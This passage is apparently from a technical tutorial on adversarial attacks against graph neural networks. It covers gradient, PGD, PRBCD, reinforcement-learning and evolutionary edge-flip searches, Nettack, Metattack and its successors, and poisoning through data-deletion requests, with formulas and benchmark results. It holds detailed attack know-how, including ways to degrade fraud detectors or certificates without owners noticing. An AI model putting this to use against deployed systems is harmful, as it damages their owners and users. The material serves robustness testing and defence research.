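The slope at $t = 0$ is −0.375, so the gradient predicts a score of 0.125 once the edge is fully present. The real score is 1/5, or 0.2, because the slope flattens as $t$ increases and the new neighbour adds to the number of values in the average. When a +1 neighbour is removed, the error is in the opposite direction. The gradient predicts 0.375, but the real score is 0.333.

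The errors follow a simple rule. If $n$ values have a mean of $s$, then for a neighbour of value $x$:

| Change | Gradient's estimate of the effect | True effect |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the neighbour | $(x-s)/n$ | $(x-s)/(n+1)$ |
| Removing the neighbour | $-(x-s)/n$ | $-(x-s)/(n-1)$ |

The gradient overestimates the effect of every addition and underestimates the effect of every removal, and the errors are largest for nodes with few edges. For a node with one neighbour, $n$ is 2 and the true effect of removing that neighbour is twice the estimate. Errors arise in the same way in a GCN, but they are less regular because a GCN weights neighbours by the degrees at both ends of each edge and has a non-linear layer.

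The remedy in this small case is to add up the slope along the whole path instead of trusting its starting value:

$$\int_0^1 -\frac{6}{(4+t)^2}\,dt = \frac{6}{5} - \frac{6}{4} = -0.3$$

This is exactly the drop from 0.5 to 0.2.

### Greedy flips

The simplest search picks one flip at a time. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) describes a widely used version, the Fast Gradient Attack. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the entries of the adjacency matrix and estimates the effect of each flip as

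$$\Delta \mathcal{L} \approx \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A_{ij}} \cdot M_{ij}$$

where $M_{ij}$ is +1 for an addition and −1 for a removal. The attack makes the flip with the best estimate, recomputes the gradient on the new graph and repeats until it has used up the budget.

This works well for a single flip. Dai and colleagues let their own version, GradArgmax, delete one edge within two links of each target. They also tried every permitted deletion to find the strongest possible attack. On Cora, GradArgmax lowered a GCN's accuracy from 81.0% to 71.3%, and the exhaustive search lowered it to 70.7%.

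Choosing several flips is harder because they interact. In the averaging example, suppose the attacker may make three changes and can add any number of −1 neighbours. An attacker who follows the gradient starts with an addition, which has an estimated drop of 0.375, against 0.125 for a removal. The second change is also an addition (0.24 against 0.16), although either change would actually lower the score by 0.2. After these two additions, the best third change gives a score of −0.2, whereas removing both +1 neighbours and adding one −1 neighbour would have given −0.333.

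Gradients can also mispredict the effect of flipping edges in trained networks. In *EvA*, Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2025) sampled pairs of possible edges at nodes in Cora-ML and compared the gradient of a GCN's loss with the actual effect of flipping them. For each node, they found several cases where the gradient had the wrong sign. They also found several pairs that moved the loss in one direction when flipped separately and in the opposite direction when flipped together.

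Greedy search can fail even earlier in graph classification. Dai and colleagues trained a model to count the connected components of small random graphs. With four rounds of message passing, its accuracy on graphs of 15 to 20 nodes was 98.9%. GradArgmax lowered this to 95.8%, a smaller drop than random changes caused (to 95.1%). They suggest that this is because the readout passes nearly the same gradient back to every node, which leaves little to distinguish one edge from another.

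The search computes one gradient per flip, and each gradient covers every pair of nodes. This is feasible on Cora, where a 5% budget means 264 gradients of about three million entries each, but memory and time grow with the square of the number of nodes.

### Integrated gradients

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data*, replaced the gradient at one point with an integral. Their example is ReLU($x$), which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, but has a computed gradient of 0 at $x=0$, so a greedy attack would overlook that input.

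Integrating along each edge separately would mean following millions of paths. Wu and colleagues therefore change all the edges together. For existing edges, the path runs from an empty graph to the current one, and for missing edges it runs between the current graph and one in which every pair of nodes shares an edge. They compute the gradient at $m$ points along each path and average:

$$\mathrm{IG}_{ij} \approx \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F\left(A^{(k)}\right)}{\partial A_{ij}}$$

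$A^{(k)}$ is the graph at the $k$-th point, and $F$ is the probability that the model gives to the target's current class. A high score marks an existing edge worth removing, and a strongly negative score marks a missing edge worth adding. The attack sorts the candidates and flips them in order until the budget runs out. It can score features in the same way.

The scores become approximate again when all the edges share a path. In the averaging example, letting the three existing edges grow together from 0 to 1 gives each +1 neighbour a score of 0.141, closer to the true 0.167 than the gradient's 0.125. On a GCN, Wu and colleagues checked the scores around one target by removing each node and edge in turn. Twenty points along the path were enough for the scores to match the effects of removal closely, while the plain gradient gave some importance to almost every edge, including many whose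 removal made no difference. They use more points for targets near the boundary between two classes and stop adding points when the results settle.

The measured gain from integrated gradients was small. Among 100 random nodes of Cora, an attack with plain gradients left four correctly classified, and the integrated version left none. On Citeseer, another citation network, the numbers were six and one. Both attacks succeeded on nearly every node, so the experiment could hardly have shown a large difference. The method also computes all its scores before the first flip, so it misses interactions between flips, which a greedy search partly accounts for by recomputing its gradient.

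### Topology PGD

Another approach is to optimise all the flips at once. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, give each pair of nodes a variable $s_{ij}$ that is 0 to leave the pair alone and 1 to flip it. They then let $s_{ij}$ take any value in between, which is the relaxation:

$$A'_{ij} = A_{ij} + (1 - 2A_{ij})\,s_{ij}, \qquad 0 \le s_{ij} \le 1, \qquad \sum_{i<j} s_{ij} \le \Delta$$

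A missing edge gets the weight $s_{ij}$, and an existing edge keeps the weight $1 - s_{ij}$. The attack then runs as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the attack loss with respect to all the $s_{ij}$ and take a step.
2. Clip the values to between 0 and 1. If they add up to more than the budget $\Delta$, go back to the unclipped values and subtract the same amount $\mu$ from each before clipping, with $\mu$ chosen so that the total equals $\Delta$.
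3. Repeat with gradually smaller steps. Xu and colleagues used 200 rounds.
4. Treat each $s_{ij}$ as the probability of a flip, draw 20 random graphs, discard those over budget and keep the most harmful of the rest.

The second step is the projection that gives PGD its name. Suppose three pairs have the values 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2 and the budget is one flip. The total is 1.8, which exceeds the budget, so the attack subtracts 0.3 from each value and clips the negative result to 0, leaving 0.6, 0.4 and 0. A random draw from these values still flips both remaining pairs 24% of the time, so the last step has to check the budget.

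Unlike a greedy search, PGD can reduce a value that it raised earlier. With a budget of 5% of Cora's edges, Xu and colleagues used PGD to increase a GCN's error rate from 18.2% to 28.0%. With the same budget, a greedy attack reached 25.2%, and DICE, a simple rule that deletes edges within classes and adds edges between them, reached only 18.9%.

One weakness of relaxation is that it optimises a graph with fractional edges, which the attacker can't use. A fractional graph may do a lot of harm while every whole-edge graph near it does much less. Its results are therefore uneven. *MUGEN* (2026), which changed node attributes in the molecule dataset MUTAG, found that a search over whole flips did more damage than relaxed PGD.

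Rounding too early causes a different failure. *Attack by Unlearning* (2026) gives the example of a step that raises a missing edge from 0 to 0.2. An attack that rounds after every step resets the edge to 0 and loses that progress. The paper calls this a fault of standard PGD, but Xu and colleagues' algorithm rounds only at the end, so the criticism applies to other implementations.

### Choosing a loss

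Topology PGD and the greedy attacks need a loss with a useful gradient. Accuracy doesn't have one, because a tiny change in an edge weight almost never changes a predicted class, so attacks usually use cross-entropy instead. Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues showed in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (2021) that cross-entropy wastes much of a global budget on nodes the model already misclassifies.

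In a two-class problem, lowering the true class's probability from 0.55 to 0.45 causes an error but adds only 0.2 to the cross-entropy. Lowering it from 0.1 to 0.01 adds 2.3, although the prediction was already wrong. An attack that maximises cross-entropy will therefore select the second change over the first, even though it causes no new error.

For a greedy attack, Geisler and colleagues solve this by leaving misclassified nodes out of the loss. On Pubmed, this doubled the loss of accuracy. It hardly helped PGD, possibly because a node drops out of the gradient as soon as the model misclassifies it. The projection can then reduce the values of the flips responsible, and the node slips back across the boundary. For PGD they use the tanh margin instead:

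$$\tanh\left(\max_{c \neq y} z_c - z_y\right)$$

where $z_c$ is the model's score for class $c$ before softmax and $y$ is the true class. This loss is steepest at the boundary between right and wrong and nearly flat far from it on both sides. It directs the budget to nodes that are close to changing class and still rewards pushing them safely across.

### PRBCD and large graphs

Topology PGD needs a value and a gradient for every pair of nodes. Geisler and colleagues estimate that attacking Pubmed this way takes about 20 GB of memory. For ogbn-arxiv, a citation graph of about 169,000 papers, the full adjacency matrix alone would take up 115 GB, while a list of the existing edges takes up only 23 MB.

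Their solution is projected randomized block coordinate descent (PRBCD), which works on a changing sample of pairs, called a block:

1. Draw $b$ pairs at random and set their flip values to 0.
2. Take a gradient step for these pairs only, then project onto the budget as in topology PGD.
3. Keep the pairs with positive values and replace the others with new random pairs. If more than half are positive, drop the lowest so that half of the block is new.
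4. After a set number of rounds, stop replacing pairs, take smaller steps to refine the values, and return to the round with the highest loss.
5. Draw random graphs from the final probabilities. As *Poisoning × Evasion* (2023) describes the procedure, the attack draws several and keeps the best.

The extra memory depends on $b$ rather than on the square of the number of nodes, but most pairs never enter a block. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023) ran PRBCD on ogbn-arxiv with blocks of one million edges and 200 rounds of replacement, so the attack could have tried at most 1.4% of the graph's roughly 14.3 billion pairs. The attack can still work, presumably because many flips do similar harm and the attacker needs only some of them. Geisler and colleagues found that block size made little difference on small graphs. On larger graphs, a small block weakened the attack, though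 more rounds could compensate.

On Cora-ML, with a budget of 10% of the edges, PRBCD reduced a GCN's accuracy from 82.7% to 64.5%, slightly below the 66.2% of ordinary topology PGD. A greedy attack on random blocks was stronger than both, reducing accuracy to 62.2%. Xu and colleagues had found the opposite order. Geisler and colleagues gave the greedy attack the loss that omits misclassified nodes, so a greedy search with a suitable loss can evidently match a more elaborate one.

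PRBCD's main achievement is scaling to large graphs. On a graph of 2.4 million products, changing about 2% of the edges reduced a GNN's accuracy to below 60%, roughly that of a network that ignores edges. The attack still needs a model that is at least approximately differentiable, and it does not guarantee how close it gets to the worst case.

### Reinforcement learning

RL-S2V, by Dai and colleagues, needs no gradient and can work from predicted labels alone. It treats an attack as a game of $m$ moves, each of which adds or removes one edge. The attacker receives a reward only after the last move, which is 1 if the model is wrong and −1 if it is right.

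The attacker learns by Q-learning, which trains a network to estimate the final reward that each possible move will lead to. Once trained, the attacker takes the move with the highest estimate. To avoid scoring every possible edge, RL-S2V chooses one end of the edge first and then the other. On the 2,485-node component of Cora, this takes 4,969 scores per move instead of 3,086,370.

The networks that produce the scores are themselves GNNs, so they can run on graphs they were not trained on. An attacker can practise on some graphs and then attack others without querying the target model, which no other search in this section allows. In the component-counting task, against a model with five rounds of message passing, RL-S2V reduced accuracy on unseen graphs of 40 to 50 nodes from 98.7% to 44.7%, while random changes reduced it to 87.3%. For a five-round model on graphs of 15 to 20 nodes, accuracy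 fell only from 97.3% to 92.0%, so the transfer is unreliable.

On Cora, where the attacker could delete one edge, accuracy on unseen targets fell from 80.2% to 75.0%. The best possible deletions would have brought it to 70.8%.

A single reward at the end gives the learner little information about which moves helped, and the problem gets worse as $m$ grows. The node classification experiments avoid this problem by allowing only one deletion. The largest of them uses a graph of 2.4 million buyers, sellers and credit cards. Geisler and colleagues make the related objection that a search for one deletion near one target doesn't have to handle the full graph.

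### Evolutionary search

Dai and colleagues also tried a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate attacks and repeatedly combines the better ones. Gradient attacks soon overtook it. Akhondzadeh and colleagues returned to the idea with EvA, which searches directly over whole flips:

1. Create 1,024 random candidates. Each is a list of $\Delta$ numbers, and each number stands for one pair of nodes to flip.
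2. Apply each list to the graph and measure the model's accuracy. Lower accuracy means a better candidate.
3. Choose parents by drawing two candidates at random and taking the better one. Build new lists from alternating sections of two parents' lists.
4. Replace about 1% of the flips at random. Each replacement has at least one end at an attacked node that the model still classifies correctly.
5. Repeat for 500 generations.

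A list of length $\Delta$ cannot exceed the budget, and its memory use grows with $\Delta$ rather than with the square of the number of nodes. The table shows the accuracy of a GCN on Cora-ML, which was 81.1% before the attack.

| Budget | After PRBCD | After EvA |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 73.2% | 69.0% |
| 5% | 66.5% | 53.0% |
| 10% | 58.5% | 42.0% |
| 20% | 47.2% | 35.4% |

These budgets are percentages of the edges that touch the attacked nodes, not of all edges. On Cora-ML, 5% is roughly 80 changes for 281 test papers. EvA turned about 79 correct predictions into errors, nearly one per change, compared with about 41 for PRBCD. The version of *EvA* published at ICLR in 2026 reports an additional drop in accuracy of about 11% over the best previous attack, averaged across all its experiments.

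Much of the gain comes from minimising accuracy directly. With a 5% budget, a basic genetic algorithm that maximised cross-entropy left the GCN's accuracy at 78.9%. Better-directed random changes (step 4) lowered it to 72.5%, switching the objective from cross-entropy to accuracy lowered it to 54.0%, and doing both lowered it to 53.0%. The choice of loss probably doesn't fully explain EvA's advantage over PRBCD, because EvA did almost as well with PRBCD's loss, the tanh margin. Akhondzadeh and colleagues think PRBCD also gets stuck in local optima that a varied population can escape.

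The advantage depends on whether the training graph includes the test papers. In the experiments above, it did not. Akhondzadeh and colleagues chose this setting because a model trained on the whole clean graph could resist an attack by memorising that graph. When they did train on the whole graph, as most earlier work on Cora had done, the three attacks they compared on a GCN came within about two points of one another at budgets of 15% and 20%.

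EvA can also attack objectives that have no useful gradient. One is the share of nodes with a certificate, a proof that no change within a stated budget alters the prediction. Some certificates depend on a majority vote over many randomly altered copies of the graph, and counting votes gives no gradient. The attack doesn't make any certificate false, but it lowered the share of certified nodes while the model's accuracy stayed the same, so an owner who checked only accuracy would not notice.

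Another such objective concerns conformal prediction, in which a model returns a set of classes instead of one. The model's owner uses labelled nodes to set a cutoff so that the set contains the right class with a chosen probability, such as 90%. EvA can change edges so that the sets miss the right class more often than the chosen probability allows, or become too large to be useful. The cutoff comes from sorting scores, which again makes gradients hard to use.

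EvA's drawback is that it needs many evaluations. A standard run takes 512,000 (500 generations of 1,024 candidates), while PRBCD took 600 gradient steps in the same experiments. A tester who owns the model can evaluate many candidates at once. On Pubmed, EvA roughly matched PRBCD in under a minute and kept improving with more time, whereas PRBCD levelled off. But an outsider who has to send half a million queries to someone else's fraud detector would probably attract attention.

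EvA has trouble attacking a single node because accuracy on one node is either 0 or 1, so it can't be used to rank failed attacks by how close they came. Akhondzadeh and colleagues use the tanh margin for single targets instead. PRBCD was still better when the attacker could make only one change, and EvA was better with two or more. With up to ten changes per target on Cora-ML, PRBCD failed on 16 nodes and EvA on two.

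Large graphs are also difficult. On ogbn-arxiv with a 1% budget, plain EvA reduced accuracy to 66.9%, making it slightly less effective than PRBCD, which reduced it to 66.3%. Splitting the attacked nodes into groups and attacking one group at a time lowered accuracy under EvA to 61.1%, and it also made PRBCD substantially more effective.

### Which search to use

For one or two flips at a single target, a tester can often try every combination. On the largest component of Cora, there are 2,484 single flips at a given node and 3,083,886 pairs. Trying all the pairs takes about six times as many evaluations as one run of EvA. Exhaustive search finds the exact worst case, which the tester can also use to measure how much a faster method misses. With three flips there are about 2.6 billion combinations, so the tester needs one of the other searches.

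| Situation | Search to start with | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| One target, a few flips, gradients available | Greedy flips or integrated gradients | Missing flips that work only in combination |
| Many targets on a small graph, gradients available | Topology PGD with the tanh margin | Losing harm when rounding to whole edges |
| A graph too large for the full adjacency matrix | PRBCD | Never trying the best pairs |
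| No useful gradient, but plenty of queries | EvA | Stopping before the search has converged |
| No queries to the target, but similar graphs to practise on | RL-S2V | Poor transfer to the new graphs |

To claim that a model is robust, a tester should run at least two different kinds of search and report the lowest accuracy. As Geisler and colleagues point out, the accuracy under any one attack is only an upper limit on the accuracy under the worst attack. With a 5% budget on Cora-ML, a tester who ran only PRBCD would have reported 66.5%, at least 13.5 points too high. It also helps to give each search more rounds, a larger block or a larger population until the result stops changing. If a search is still finding graphs that lower accuracy further when it stops, the resulting accuracy depends mostly on how long it ran.

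## Attacks that add or remove edges

Most comparisons of edge attacks include Nettack and Metattack. Nettack makes a GNN misclassify one chosen node, while Metattack alters a graph before training so that the trained model makes more mistakes across the whole graph. Both search greedily using a surrogate model, so the attacker doesn't need the target model's weights.

### Nettack

Zügner and colleagues begin by removing the ReLU from the GCN, which makes it linear and merges its two weight matrices into a single matrix $W$:

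$$Z' = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\hat{A}^2 X W\right)$$

The attacker trains $W$ once, on the clean graph, and then keeps it fixed. The softmax can go too, because it shifts the log-probabilities of all classes at a node by the same amount and Nettack only compares classes with each other. The loss for a target $v$ becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_s = \max_{c \neq c_{\mathrm{old}}} \left[\hat{A}^2 X W\right]_{v,c} - \left[\hat{A}^2 X W\right]_{v,c_{\mathrm{old}}}$$

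This is the lead of the best wrong class over the original one. The attack then runs as follows:

1. List every edge flip that touches an attacker node and leaves the graph within the limit of the degree test.
2. For each flip, calculate what $\mathcal{L}_s$ would be afterwards.
3. Do the same for every feature change that passes the word test.
4. Make the single change that gives the highest loss, whether it is an edge or a feature.
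5. Repeat until the budget runs out, then train the real model on the altered graph.

Step 2 is fast because flipping an edge leaves $XW$ unchanged. The target's scores depend only on its own row of $\hat{A}^2$, which is zero for every node more than two links away. Zügner and colleagues derived a formula that updates each entry of that row in constant time, using the old entry and the degrees of the few nodes involved. A second formula does the same for the degree test. For step 3, switching on feature $i$ of node $u$ changes the lead of class $c$ by

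$$\left[\hat{A}^2\right]_{v,u}\left(W_{i,c} - W_{i,c_{\mathrm{old}}}\right)$$

The first factor is the weight with which $u$'s features reach the target. The second is how much the feature favours class $c$ over the original class.

Nettack therefore computes the exact effect of each flip on the surrogate, whereas a gradient attack estimates it. In the averaging example, Nettack would score the first added neighbour at 0.3, the true drop, instead of the gradient's 0.375. It still picks one change at a time, so it can miss flips that work only in combination. Its scores are also exact only for the linear surrogate.

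Zügner and colleagues tested it on Cora-ML, Citeseer and PolBlogs, a network of 1,222 political blogs. They labelled 20% of the nodes, used half for training and half to decide when to stop training, and repeated the experiment on five random splits. Each target's budget was its degree plus 2. The table shows the share of targets that each model still classified correctly after retraining on the altered graph. Column Network is another message-passing model. DeepWalk learns a position for each node from random walks along the edges and ignores features.

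| | GCN, Cora-ML | Column Network, Cora-ML | DeepWalk, Cora-ML | GCN, PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean graph | 90% | 84% | 82% | 93% |
| Nettack on the target | 1% | 17% | 2% | 6% |
| FGSM, adapted to whole edges | 3% | 18% | 10% | 41% |
| Random edges to other classes | 61% | 52% | 46% | 36% |
| Nettack through five neighbours | 67% | 68% | 59% | 86% |

The Cora-ML results reflect the budget as much as Nettack itself. Random false edges alone made the GCN wrong on 39% of the targets, and FGSM came within two points of Nettack. The gap between the two attacks was wider on PolBlogs, where a blog has 27 links on average and the budgets are correspondingly large, and FGSM did worse there than random edges.

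An attacker doesn't need access to the whole graph. Nettack remained effective against a GCN on Cora-ML with access to only the 10% of the graph nearest the target. Attacking indirectly, through the target's neighbours, required more changes and access to about 75% of the graph.

### Metattack

Nettack trains its surrogate before the attack and ignores what retraining will do. Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, include the retraining in the objective:

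$$\max_{A'} \; \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{atk}}\left(f_{\theta^*}(A')\right) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_\theta L_{\mathrm{train}}\left(f_\theta(A')\right)$$

This is a two-level problem, with training nested inside the attack. The attacker wants the model to misclassify the unlabelled nodes but doesn't have their true labels. Meta-Self, the stronger version of Metattack, trains a surrogate on the clean graph, uses its predictions as labels for the unlabelled nodes, and maximises the loss on those nodes. Another version, Meta-Train, maximises the loss on the training nodes instead.

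The method treats the adjacency matrix as a setting of the training procedure and differentiates through the training itself. With plain gradient descent and step size $\alpha$, the weights after each step are

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha \nabla_\theta L_{\mathrm{train}}(\theta_t, A)$$

Every $\theta_t$ depends on $A$, so after $T$ steps the gradient has two parts:

$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{atk}}}{dA} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{atk}}}{\partial A} + \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{atk}}}{\partial \theta_T}\cdot\frac{d\theta_T}{dA}$$

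The meta-gradient has two parts. The first is the ordinary evasion gradient, and the second measures how an edge changes the trained weights.

A model with one weight $w$ shows what the second part adds. It scores each node as $w$ times the node's neighbourhood average. The only training node is the one from the averaging example, with an average of 0.5 and a desired score of 1. Starting from $w = 0$, one gradient step of size 1 on half the squared error sets $w$ to 0.5, so a distant test node with an average of 1 gets a score of 0.5. If the attacker links the training node to a −1 neighbour, its average drops to 0.2, and the same step sets $w$ to 0.2. The test node's score falls to 0.2 although nothing near it has changed. The evasion gradient for that edge is zero, while the meta-gradient is −0.375.

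Before each flip, Metattack trains the surrogate for 100 steps from a new random start and computes the meta-gradient. It reverses the gradient's sign for existing edges, then makes the permitted flip with the highest value. A flip may not disconnect a node or violate the degree test. A 5% budget on Cora-ML means 399 flips and therefore 399 training runs. Each run must stay in memory until backpropagation through it is complete.

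Zügner and Günnemann tested two cheaper versions. The first-order version drops the second part of the gradient. The other adds up ordinary gradients along the training run and treats the weights at each step as fixed:

$$\sum_{t} \left[\lambda \nabla_A L_{\mathrm{train}}(\theta_t, A) + (1-\lambda)\nabla_A L_{\mathrm{self}}(\theta_t, A)\right]$$

Here $L_{\mathrm{self}}$ is the loss on the predicted labels and $\lambda$ sets the balance. This version doesn't need second derivatives or a stored training run. The table gives the error rate of a retrained GCN on the unlabelled nodes after the attack changes 5% of the edges.

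| | Cora-ML | Citeseer | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean graph | 16.6% | 28.5% | 6.4% |
| First-order | 17.2% | 28.3% | 7.8% |
| DICE | 18.0% | 28.9% | 11.2% |
| Summed gradients, $\lambda = 1$ | 21.8% | 31.9% | 11.9% |
| Summed gradients, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 20.7% | 28.6% | 19.8% |
| Meta-Self | 24.5% | 34.6% | 22.5% |

On Cora-ML, Meta-Self caused about 200 additional errors with 399 edge flips. On Citeseer, the altered edges made the GCN less accurate than a classifier that ignores edges. The first-order version was less effective than DICE on all three graphs, so most of Metattack's strength comes from accounting for how edge changes affect training. DICE had the advantage of using every node's true label.

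In another experiment, Zügner and Günnemann used Metattack to change 25% of Cora-ML's edges, then tested the weights trained on each graph on the other. Weights trained on the clean graph still reached 83% accuracy on the altered one, compared with 85% on the clean one. Weights trained on the altered graph reached only 52% even on the clean graph. Metattack therefore damages training but hardly affects a model whose weights are already fixed. This makes the graphs it produces a poor test of evasion, because almost any fixed model will seem robust to them.

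### What later attacks repaired

Later attacks keep Metattack's loop and change the loss, the surrogate or the choice of flip. Peng and Xu (2026) review the main changes in *Surrogate as Teacher*. AtkSE stabilizes the meta-gradient by averaging it with momentum. EpoAtk explores alternatives to the top-ranked flip because the gradient can be misleading. Geisler and colleagues had found that evasion attacks using cross-entropy waste flips on nodes that the model already misclassifies. GraD addresses this problem by replacing the logarithm of the original class's probability with the probability itself. *Debiased Graph Poisoning Attack via Contrastive Surrogate Objective* (2024) introduced Metacon after finding that Metattack's flips fall unevenly on labelled and unlabelled nodes.

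Peng and Xu's own attack, MetaDist, targets two remaining weaknesses. Meta-Self gives each unlabelled node a single predicted class, even where the surrogate was unsure, and it never updates those classes as the graph changes. MetaDist uses two surrogates instead. A teacher, first trained on the clean graph, gives each node a probability for every class, $p_{i,c}$. A student, retrained after every flip, gives $q_{i,c}$. The attack makes them disagree as much as possible, as measured by the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

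$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{atk}} = \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{i \in U}\sum_c q_{i,c} \ln\frac{q_{i,c}}{p_{i,c}}$$

where $U$ is the set of unlabelled nodes. Ordinary KL divergence exchanges the roles of $p$ and $q$, which has a large effect on where the budget goes. Take two classes and a teacher that gives the original class a probability of 0.95. The table shows the size of the gradient at one node, which determines how strongly the node influences the choice of flip.

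| Student's probability for the original class | Cross-entropy | Ordinary KL | GraD's loss | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 1.47 |
| 0.05 | 1.90 | 1.80 | 0.10 | 0.56 |

Cross-entropy and ordinary KL give the most weight to the node that is already misclassified, while GraD's loss and reverse KL give the most weight to the node near the decision boundary. Reverse KL weights that node about three times as heavily as GraD's loss does.

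Peng and Xu update the teacher with one small step after each flip, using the gradient from the student's training. Fully retraining it on the altered graph would make it identical to the student, leaving no disagreement to increase, while never updating it would make its predictions unreliable on a heavily altered graph.

The table below compares MetaDist with other attacks, each with a budget of 5% of the edges. It shows the mean accuracy of a GCN retrained ten times on each altered graph.

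| | Cora | Citeseer | PolBlogs | Cora-ML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean graph | 82.8% | 72.1% | 95.2% | 85.6% |
| Random flips | 81.8% | 71.7% | 91.7% | 84.9% |
| Topology PGD, cross-entropy | 83.7% | 72.4% | 93.2% | 85.7% |
| Meta-Self | 75.2% | 68.3% | 77.6% | 80.6% |
| AtkSE | 77.2% | 65.2% | 76.0% | 75.4% |
| Metacon, better of two versions | 76.8% | 65.4% | 74.0% | 78.6% |
| GraD | 69.5% | 60.5% | 74.4% | 79.9% |
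| MetaDist | 67.2% | 57.6% | 68.1% | 73.8% |

Fixes to Metattack that preceded MetaDist helped on only some graphs. AtkSE and Metacon were weaker than the original Metattack on Cora, yet AtkSE came second on Cora-ML, where GraD gained little. MetaDist was the strongest attack on every graph, and most of its gain comes from the loss. On Cora, replacing reverse KL with ordinary KL raised the GCN's accuracy from 67.2% to 75.0%, about the same as under Meta-Self. Freezing the teacher raised it only to 68.4%, a difference within the variation between runs. The adaptive teacher mattered more on Citeseer and PolBlogs, where freezing it raised accuracy by about four points.

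### Transfer from the surrogate

All these attacks depend on transfer, meaning that changes chosen against the surrogate must also harm the real model. In *A Survey of Adversarial Learning on Graph*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) call an attack "no-box" when it targets a surrogate that the attacker built from a limited understanding of the real model. They expect such attacks to do little harm in most cases, unless the surrogate transfers well.

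Attacks transfer between models because most graph models use the same neighbourhoods. The clearest example is Nettack's success against DeepWalk, which uses neither graph convolutions nor features. But an attack is usually weaker after transfer. On PolBlogs, the GCN still classified about 6% of Nettack's targets correctly, compared with about 47% for Column Network. *Attacking Graph-based Classification via Manipulating the Graph Structure* (2019) compared Nettack with an attack designed for a different kind of classifier, and found that Nettack was stronger against a GCN but weaker against LINE, which learns node positions from edges.

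Peng and Xu describe MetaDist's transfer as excellent because it also beats its rivals against a graph attention network (GAT), a GNN that learns how much weight to give each neighbour. But on Cora the attack lost more than half of its effect, lowering a GCN's accuracy by 15.5 points and a GAT's by 5.8. On Cora-ML the drops were 11.9 and 8.7 points, and there AtkSE did equally well against the GAT. Anyone testing a GAT should include a GAT among the surrogates before concluding that attention makes the model safer.

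### Which edges do the damage

The successful attacks mostly join nodes that don't belong together. Zügner and Günnemann sorted Meta-Self's changes to Cora-ML by type:

| | Same class | Different classes |
|---|---|---|
| Edges added | 9.4% | 71.4% |
| Edges removed | 15.3% | 3.9% |

Nearly 87% of the changes make the graph less homophilous, as one would expect of an attack on a model that averages over neighbours. Some defences filter out edges that reduce homophily.

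Additions are probably so common because the attacker has far more of them to choose from. Cora-ML has nearly 500 unconnected pairs of nodes for every edge. The attacker can connect a node to the most misleading node in the graph, but can only disconnect it from one of its few existing neighbours.

Following this pattern isn't enough to make an attack strong. Every change that DICE makes fits it, but DICE raised the GCN's error rate on Cora-ML by only 1.4 points, compared with 7.9 for Meta-Self. Zügner and Günnemann also compared the added edges with ordinary ones by the distance between the nodes they join, the degrees of those nodes, and the number of shortest paths that run through the edges. They found no clear difference, only a slight tendency for the added edges to join distant nodes with few edges, and left open why these edges are so harmful. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on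 Graphs* (2020) describes a follow-up that statistically analysed the patterns in Nettack's changes and used those patterns to rank new changes.

The GCN's weights plausibly explain the preference for nodes with few edges. Suppose a target has three neighbours and the attacker adds a fourth, which brings the target's degree to 5, counting its edge to itself. If the new neighbour had one edge before, its degree is now 3 and its features get a weight of $1/\sqrt{15}$, or 0.26. If it had 29 edges before, the weight is $1/\sqrt{155}$, or 0.08, which is about a third as much.

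### Why nodes with few edges fall first

Degree matters even more for the target node. In the averaging example, the values of the node and its three neighbours add up to 2. Each added −1 neighbour lowers the sum by 1, so the attacker needs three to turn the score negative. If the node instead had 30 neighbours in the same proportions, 20 with +1 and 10 with −1, the sum including its own +1 would be 11, and the attacker would need twelve additions to turn the score negative.

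With these proportions, a node with $d$ neighbours is misclassified after $d/3 + 2$ additions. An attacker with a fixed number of changes per target will succeed against poorly connected nodes first, and an attacker with a global budget causes the most errors by targeting them. Well-connected nodes need more false edges in total but fewer relative to their number of neighbours. A node with 30 neighbours needs 12 false edges, or 40% of its original neighbour count, while a node with 3 neighbours needs 3, or 100%.

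A budget that grows with degree therefore hides the difference. Nettack's rule of degree plus 2 allows five changes for the small node in this example and 32 for the large one, both far more than enough. Zügner and colleagues found only a slight trend under that rule. After the attack, the GCN correctly classified 0.3% of the targets with one to five edges and about 5% of those with more than 100. Ngo and colleagues include the best-connected nodes among their targets, which is most informative when every target gets the same number of changes.

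### Poisoning through deletion requests

Metattack harms the model during training. *Attack by Unlearning* (2026) describes an attack that takes effect when the owner deletes data. Privacy laws such as the EU's GDPR give people a right to have their data removed. Retraining a GNN after every request takes a lot of computation, so owners may use approximate unlearning, which adjusts the existing weights to resemble those of a model trained without the data. The attacker opens accounts, waits until the owner has trained the model on them, and then asks for their deletion. The attacker wants the model to work normally until then, and to keep working when ordinary users request deletion.

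The attacker doesn't know which unlearning method the owner uses and approximates it with one gradient step on a surrogate:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{un}} = \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta\left(L_{\mathrm{keep}} - \gamma L_{\mathrm{forget}}\right)$$

$L_{\mathrm{keep}}$ is the loss on the labelled nodes that stay, $L_{\mathrm{forget}}$ is the loss on the nodes that leave, and $\gamma$ controls the strength of forgetting. The step is differentiable, so the attacker can adjust the injected accounts' features and edges by gradient ascent to maximise the loss after the step, then round the edges.

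The same formula suggests why deletion can do harm. If training has converged on both groups together, their gradients cancel, and to first order the loss of a test node $v$ changes by

$$\Delta L_v \approx \eta\,(1+\gamma)\;\nabla_\theta L_v \cdot \nabla_\theta L_{\mathrm{forget}}$$

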